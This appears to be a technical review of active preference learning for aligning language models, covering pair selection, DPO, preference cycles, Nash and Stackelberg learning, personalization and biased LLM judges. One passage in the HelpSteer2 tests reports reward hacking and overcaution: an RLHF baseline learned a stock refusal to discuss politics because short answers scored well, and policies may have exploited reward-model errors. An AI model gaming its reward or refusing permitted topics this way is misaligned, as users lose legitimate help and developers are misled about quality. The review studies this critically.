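Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that pairs with nearly equal utilities are the most informative. Their setting has a fixed pool of pairs and a linear utility, and the goal is to predict the better response in every pair with as few labels as possible. Once the error bar for a pair's utility gap excludes zero, the better response is clear and the pair needs no more labels.

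Their greedy rule picks the pair with the largest remaining uncertainty, which is the error bar minus the size of the estimated gap. Suppose the pool contains three pairs:

| Pair | Estimated gap | Error bar | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | ±1.5 | -0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | ±1.0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.1 | ±0.2 | 0.1 |

The greedy rule picks pair 2. A rule based only on the largest error bar would pick pair 1, although the answer there is already clear, and one based only on the smallest gap would pick pair 3, which the learner has already measured quite precisely.

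The greedy rule can need far fewer labels than choosing by the error bar alone. Suppose the pool has d unrelated pairs, all with a gap of 1 except for one with a small gap epsilon. Choosing by the error bar alone spreads the labels almost evenly, so the number needed grows as d/epsilon². The greedy rule stops labelling the easy pairs early and needs only about d + 1/epsilon². With 100 pairs and epsilon = 0.1, the greedy rule needs 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. However, the greedy rule uses earlier answers to choose pairs, and the error bars in this calculation are valid only if the choice doesn't depend on those answers.

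A second algorithm by Zhao and Jun has a full guarantee. It divides the labels among the pairs to minimise the largest ratio of a pair's estimation variance to its squared gap. At the end, it collects fresh labels on the same pairs, so that the final estimate does not depend on data that influenced the choice of pairs. The leading term of the label count is close to the best possible when the gaps are moderate. But for 100 pairs with 15 features and gaps of up to 1, the formula for the warm-up phase requires more than 6 million labels at 95% confidence, whereas Zhao and Jun used 75 in their experiment of that size.

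Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on human preferences that Anthropic had collected earlier, using a linear reward model on top of a fixed language model. Over 50 runs, reward models trained on the comparisons it chose predicted held-out preferences more accurately than those trained on comparisons chosen at random or by four other rules. They then used the reward models to choose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Two other reward models rated the greedy rule's choices higher on average than those of all five alternatives, though some differences were within the margin of error. The pairs already existed, so the test needed no extra responses for the pool. It covered only one data set and one fixed language model, and Zhao and Jun did not fine-tune any language model.

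A simulated test shows that a small gap alone is not enough reason to choose a pair for labelling. Of the 100 pairs, 40 had small gaps and nearly the same features, apart from their sign. A rule that always picked the smallest estimated gap used most of its labels on these 40 pairs, which gave little information about the other features. It established the better response for far fewer pairs than any other method.

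### Measuring a gap and training on it

The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because they serve different purposes. Suppose response x beats x' with probability p, and the model in training currently predicts this with probability q. Under the DPO loss, a win for x pushes the model towards x with a strength proportional to 1 - q, and a loss pushes it away with a strength proportional to q. The average push towards x is therefore proportional to

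p(1 - q) - (1 - p)q = p - q.

At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference model, so q is one half for every pair. If the utility gap is 0.2, then p is 0.55 and the average push is 0.05. If the gap is 3, then p is 0.95 and the push is 0.45, nine times as strong. But comparing the pair with the 0.2 gap gives about 5.5 times as much information about its gap, because the slope of the sigmoid is 0.247 at a gap of 0.2 and 0.045 at a gap of 3.

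A developer who wants a reward model that can rank similar responses should therefore include near-ties. Zhao and Jun measure this ability with their best-of-eight test. A developer who wants to move a language model quickly away from bad responses with DPO should prefer large gaps, as the fine-tuning results of Melikidze and colleagues suggest. Zhao and Jun's goal counts every wrongly ranked pair equally, although confusing two nearly equal responses loses almost no utility. They leave open how much a more accurate reward model improves a language model trained with it.

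The formula also suggests why choosing pairs with large gaps can stop helping. Lin and colleagues tested an earlier method, APLP, which favours pairs with a large gap according to the model being trained. On Llama 2 it started well but ended worse than random selection. If the model predicts the winner with probability 0.95 and the true probability is also 0.95, then p - q is zero and the model learns nothing from the pair on average. DRTS and DeltaUCB avoid this problem because a separate reward model estimates the gap and DPO training starts only after the loop has finished.

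Large gaps in quality also require some bad responses in the pool. When Melikidze and colleagues restricted the pool to the 15 largest models, DRTS gained only 0.017, compared with 0.112 for all 30 models in the same test. With the five largest and five smallest models, it gained 0.090 using a third as many responses as the full pool. A developer who draws every response from one strong model will mostly get pairs that are close to ties.

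## What if no single utility function explains the answers?

The Bradley-Terry model can fail in at least four ways. A group's preferences may form a cycle, annotators may have different tastes, the judge may be biased, and people may be unable to tell similar options apart. Cycles are the most serious problem, because no utility function fits them. In the other three cases, each person can still have a utility function, and adding a term for the user, the judge's bias or the smallest noticeable difference can often fix the model.

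### Consistent people, inconsistent group

Suppose a third of the annotators rank three responses in the order A, B, C, another third in the order B, C, A, and the rest in the order C, A, B. A randomly chosen annotator then prefers A to B with probability 2/3, and the same holds for B over C and C over A. Every response loses to another in a majority of comparisons, so there is no Condorcet winner. A utility function would need f(A) > f(B) > f(C) > f(A), which is impossible, even though every annotator is consistent.

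A learner that assumes a utility function doesn't detect the cycle. If it has compared only A with B and B with C, it estimates both utility gaps as log 2 ≈ 0.69 and predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, when the true figure is 33%. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor and colleagues point out that leaving out a different pair would make B or C look best. An active learner chooses its own pairs, so its early choices can determine which response it recommends.

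Algorithms such as RUCB instead keep a table of winning probabilities. With enough data, the table shows every option clearly losing to some other option, so none qualifies as a possible Condorcet winner. Regret is also undefined, because there is no best action to measure it against.

### Goals that always exist

The substitutes for a Condorcet winner differ when the groups are unequal. Suppose the three groups make up 40%, 35% and 25% of the annotators. The table shows how often each response wins and its Borda score, which here is its average win rate against the other two responses.

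| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.525 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.550 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.425 |

B is the Borda winner, although 65% of annotators prefer A to B. If every pair is compared equally often, a fitted Bradley-Terry model would also rank B first, because the fit matches each response's total number of wins.

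The Borda winner depends on which other options are included. If we add a near-copy of B, A's score rises to 0.567 and B's falls to 0.533, so A becomes the winner. This is a serious weakness when comparing responses from a language model, which can produce endless variations of the same response.

In 2015, Dudík and colleagues proposed another goal for dueling bandits, the *von Neumann winner*. This is a way of picking an option at random so that the pick beats any given option at least half the time. In the example, it picks A with probability 0.5, B with 0.2 and C with 0.3. It beats A with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.5, and the same is true for B and C. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that a von Neumann winner always exists. If B is copied, the two copies share its probability of 0.2 and nothing else changes. But the policy still has to produce one response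 at a time, and for each response there is another that a majority would have preferred.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied this idea to language models in *Nash learning from human feedback*. They replace the reward model with a network that takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that people prefer the first. Two policies then play against each other. The first policy, pi, tries to maximise

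P(pi beats pi') - tau KL(pi, pi_ref) + tau KL(pi', pi_ref),

and its opponent, pi', tries to minimise it. The constant tau penalises each player for moving away from the reference policy. At a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can do better by changing only its own policy. Without the penalty, the equilibrium policy is a von Neumann winner.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that without the penalty, the solution is random exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. If there are also no ties, it randomises over at least three responses. They see this randomness as a way to preserve minority preferences. But if 51% of annotators prefer one response to all others, the solution always gives that response. Even in a cycle, the probabilities don't match the sizes of the groups. In the example, 35% of annotators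 like B best, but the policy produces it only 20% of the time.

### Letting one player answer second

Pásztor and colleagues object that random answers are undesirable when users need consistency, and that each player in the Nash game has to learn against an opponent that keeps changing. They propose a game in which the players take turns instead. The Leader tries to write a response that is hard to improve on, then the Follower reads it and tries to write one that people will prefer.

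In the example with unequal groups, the Follower's best reply is C against A, A against B, and B against C. The Leader therefore wins 40% of the time with A, 35% with B and 25% with C, so it chooses A. Neither player gains by randomising, because the Follower sees the response it has to beat and can pick the best reply. Each Leader response then has a fixed chance of winning, and the Leader can pick the one with the highest, so a deterministic solution always exists when there is no KL penalty. With the penalty on both players, the solution is unique but generally random.

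MaxMinLCB also has a leader and a follower, but it assumes a utility function and uses the game only to decide which question to ask. In Stackelberg learning, the game defines the goal, so it would still be needed if the preference probabilities were known exactly. Both policies remain in use after training.

The Follower can also help a single user whose taste differs from the majority's. Suppose the user belongs to one of three equal groups and asks for new responses until they get their favourite. Independent draws from the Nash policy produce the favourite within two attempts 56% of the time and within three 70% of the time. With a Leader and a Follower, the figures are 67% and 100%, because the Follower goes round the cycle. Any policy that avoided repeating itself would do equally well here. If there is a Condorcet winner, the Follower's best reply is to repeat it, which doesn't help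 a user who dislikes it.

### Tests of the Leader and the Follower

Pásztor and colleagues tested the method on HelpSteer2, a set of 11,826 dialogues that people rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They treated the five criteria as five annotators, two of whom prefer simple and short responses. They trained a reward model for each criterion and defined the probability that one response beats another as the share of the five models that score the first higher. All methods started from the same 0.5-billion-parameter language model. The table shows how often the row's response won.

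| Method | Against the starting model | Against the Nash model |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF (RLOO) | 0.593 | 0.393 |
| Nash learning | 0.721 | – |
| Stackelberg Leader | 0.734 | 0.503 |
| Stackelberg Follower | 0.800 | 0.594 |

The Leader did about as well as Nash learning. The Follower won 60.5% of the time against the response it had read, but this requires generating a second response. When the Nash model received the same instruction to improve its own responses, the new versions won only 49.3% of the time, so the gain seems to come from training the model to revise.

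The same five reward models trained and graded the policies, so part of the gain may come from exploiting their errors. The RLHF baseline was also weak because it had learned to give a stock refusal to discuss politics, which scored well for being short and simple. That failure came from the reward and the penalty, so it is little evidence of how much harm preference cycles do.

A larger test used the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model and a language model as judge. On AlpacaEval 2 with a correction for length, the Leader scored 35.0 and the Follower 44.6, compared with 33.4 for a DPO model trained from the same starting point. Without the correction, DPO scored highest at 40.2, compared with 25.6 for the Leader and 34.5 for the Follower. The Follower was also worse at following instructions, scoring 61.9% on IFEval against 75.2% for DPO. The comparison did not include a Nash model.

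### How common are cycles?

Liu and colleagues show that a reward model can reproduce every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. They also prove that with three or more annotators, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. This result assumes that each annotator independently draws a ranking of the responses according to weights assigned to the possible rankings.

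The proof holds only if these weights stay within fixed limits, which is a strong assumption. Ten responses have 3.6 million possible rankings. If one ranking had 1,000 times the weight of any other, only 0.03% of annotators would choose it. Under the model, annotators therefore agree very little about long lists, whereas real annotators mostly agree that a coherent answer is better than gibberish. A cycle among poor responses also doesn't stop a learner from finding the best response, and this was usually true for the search-ranking functions of Zoghi and colleagues.

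Some cycles in published experiments come from how researchers combined ratings. Using the five HelpSteer2 criteria, Pásztor and colleagues found cycles among 20 responses for 57% of prompts. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) describes test sets of 216 to 363 cyclic cases, built from UltraFeedback by changing the criterion from one comparison to the next. Both results show that using several criteria can produce cycles, but they don't measure how often people's overall judgments are cyclic. Pásztor and colleagues do, however, cite other work that observed cycles in human preferences.

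### One utility function per person

Even without a cycle, differences in taste can make a single fitted utility function rank options differently from their average utility. Suppose 60% of customers prefer A to B by a utility gap of 2, and 40% prefer B to A by a gap of 6. A wins 53% of comparisons, so the fitted function ranks A higher, although B's average utility is higher by 1.2. This happens because a very strong preference adds hardly any more wins than a moderate one.

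If the learner doesn't know who gave which answer, more comparisons may not help. Suppose half the annotators rank A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. Every pair is then split evenly, as if everyone had tossed a coin. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise answers alone cannot identify the hidden types of annotators, and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. In this example, such rankings would always put B in the middle. Several answers known to come from the same person would also reveal the pattern, because anyone who chose A over B would also choose B over C.

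Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, study a tutor that knows which answers come from the same student. Each student asks 24 questions and chooses between two answers to each, written in two of six teaching styles. The algorithm, CODuel, learns a separate linear utility for each student:

1. After each session, it updates its estimate of how the utility weights vary across students.
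2. It uses this distribution as the prior for the next student and updates it after every choice.
3. It picks the two styles with the lowest expected regret, counting both the current question and what the answer will reveal for later ones.
4. It uses the shared prior only while that prior predicts past students' choices better than learning each student from scratch.

The tutor must always show two different styles, so some regret is unavoidable. Puech and colleagues measure the regret above that minimum, and the table shows how much of this excess each method removed compared with choosing styles at random. Each test used 350 simulated students and new topics. The students either had one of eight new profiles or combined a range of traits, and in one test they also had added quirks.

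| Method | Eight profiles | Mixed traits | Traits and quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODuel | 48% | 44% | 46% |
| CODuel without sharing between students | 30% | 27% | 28% |
| CoLSTIM for each student | 33% | 28% | 28% |
| RUCB for all students together | 17% | 32% | 34% |
| Best linear utility per student, in hindsight | 85% | 81% | 82% |

Sharing information between students accounts for most of CODuel's lead. A single bell curve over the weights worked as well as a mixture of several, so the algorithm doesn't need to sort students into types. The check in step 4 matters when students have nothing in common. In a simulation of that case, sharing information without it gave 13% more regret than learning about each student separately.

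CODuel has no regret bound, and a language model simulated the students. Two of the researchers also judged 204 comparisons by guessing what the described students would prefer. They agreed with each other on 69.6% of the comparisons and with the language model on 74.0% and 73.0%. The simulation is therefore about as reliable as the researchers' guesses, but neither measures what real students prefer.

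### Judges with a bias

Replacing human annotators with a language model introduces the model's biases, such as favouring longer responses. A developer can calibrate the model on human data, but the calibration may fail once an algorithm chooses which pairs to compare. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse this effect in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*.

Suppose the better of two responses has a utility 1 higher for people, and the judge adds 0.5 to the utility of the longer one. The judge then picks the better response 82% of the time if it is longer and 62% of the time if it is shorter. If both cases are equally common, the average is 72%, close to the human rate of 73%, so the judge looks well calibrated. If an algorithm selects pairs in which the better response is longer 90% of the time, the average rises to 80%, and the learner estimates the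 gap as 1.37 instead of 1. Collecting more of the judge's answers on such pairs doesn't correct the error.

Du and colleagues therefore estimate the human utility and the judge's bias together, using some human labels as an anchor. This changes which pairs are informative. The judge's answers reflect the utility gap plus the bias when the better response is longer, and the gap minus the bias when it is shorter. The learner needs both kinds of pair to separate the gap from the bias. If there are no human labels and every answer is equally noisy, 100 comparisons split 90 to 10 give only as much information about the gap as 36 split evenly. Their method, Nuisance-Adjusted Optimal Design (NAOD), subtracts this lost information and favours the pairs that matter most for the final policy.

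NAOD was tested on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, with 17 language models as judges. It reduced the estimated policy regret by 29.1% compared with the same method without the subtraction. However, this regret was measured against a preference model fitted to other human votes. NAOD predicted people's actual choices correctly 58.27% of the time, compared with 58.21% for the version without the subtraction and 58.22% for random selection, so its practical benefit is still unproven. NAOD also needs enough earlier data to learn what the bias looks like. In a simulation with little such data, it did worse than the version that ignores the loss.

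### Differences too small to notice

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that even a tiny utility gap shifts the odds slightly. *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* replaces this assumption with a threshold gamma, the *just-noticeable difference*. The person perceives f(x) - f(x') plus some noise. They choose x if this noisy difference is above gamma, choose x' if it is below -gamma, and otherwise report no difference.

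Under Bradley-Terry, near-ties give the most information about the size of a gap. With a threshold, the most informative comparisons have gaps close to gamma, because a gap far below gamma almost always produces "no difference" and one far above it almost always produces the same winner. The method, CPBO, learns gamma from the answers and picks the action whose comparison with the previous one should reveal most about the maximum utility.

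*Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* reports the following average shortfall of the recommended action after 30 rounds. EUBO is a close relative of qEUBO.

| Function | Random pairs with no noticeable difference | EUBO | CPBO with gamma = 0 | CPBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branin | 21% | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Six-hump | 34% | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.009 |
| Bohachevsky | 11% | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
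| Levy13 | 17% | 0.016 | 0.029 | 0.011 |
| Bukin6 | 10% | 0.126 | 0.155 | 0.115 |
| Cross-Tray | 20% | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.150 |
| Ackley | 21% | 0.149 | 0.163 | 0.093 |

CPBO's lead is statistically significant on every function except Cross-Tray. The simulated answers followed exactly the model that CPBO assumes, which favours it. When every answer was definite, EUBO did better than CPBO. On Branin and Levy13, modelling the threshold began to help when people would notice no difference in about 10% of random pairs.

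The threshold gamma also has to influence the choice of comparisons. On Branin, two rules that used the same three-answer model but ignored gamma when selecting actions had shortfalls of 0.039 and 0.047, about twice CPBO's.

In one trial, three human operators used CPBO to adjust a machine that makes plant-based meat substitutes. Each reported no difference two to four times. All three were satisfied with the final settings and failed to find better ones by hand in one to four attempts. The trial did not compare CPBO with another algorithm.

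### How well does a single utility fit?

There are good practical reasons to keep the utility model. Comparisons determine the utilities up to a constant, and the model takes little compute to fit and can predict pairs that nobody has compared. To choose the best of eight responses, a reward model computes eight scores, while a network that judges pairs may need 28 comparisons. A model can also be wrong in detail and still predict well, and the utility model usually fitted the data in Bradley's taste tests.

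*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested whether any single utility could explain the choices of seven language models. Each model compared 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, whom a runaway car should sacrifice, which city is larger and which isotope has the longer half-life. If the answers came from a single utility with independent noise, then whenever A beats B and B beats C, A would beat C by at least the larger of those two margins. Interleaved Filter relies on the same condition. In nearly all cases, the models violated it far more often than chance would allow, even when the wording and order of the options stayed the same. This matters for preference data labelled by language models, such as the data in ActiveUltraFeedback.

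A statistical test can reject the model even when a more complex one predicts little better. Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models and tested it on held-out pairs. The mixture improved predictions mainly for half-lives and the car dilemmas, with little or no gain for jokes and cities. Chawla and colleagues attribute the small gains to the mixture finding almost a single component there, but their results show several components for five of the seven models on jokes. The half-life questions have correct answers, so extra components can also represent mistakes instead of tastes.

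Chawla and colleagues fitted the same mixture to people's answers to the car dilemmas. The largest component, with a weight of 59%, favours saving children and pregnant women, while another, with a weight of 26%, favours doctors and executives. Because the data are pairwise, this division depends on the assumption that each component follows the Bradley-Terry model, and they acknowledge that they cannot check the components independently. If the division is real, a single utility function would average the preferences of two groups that disagree about whom to save.
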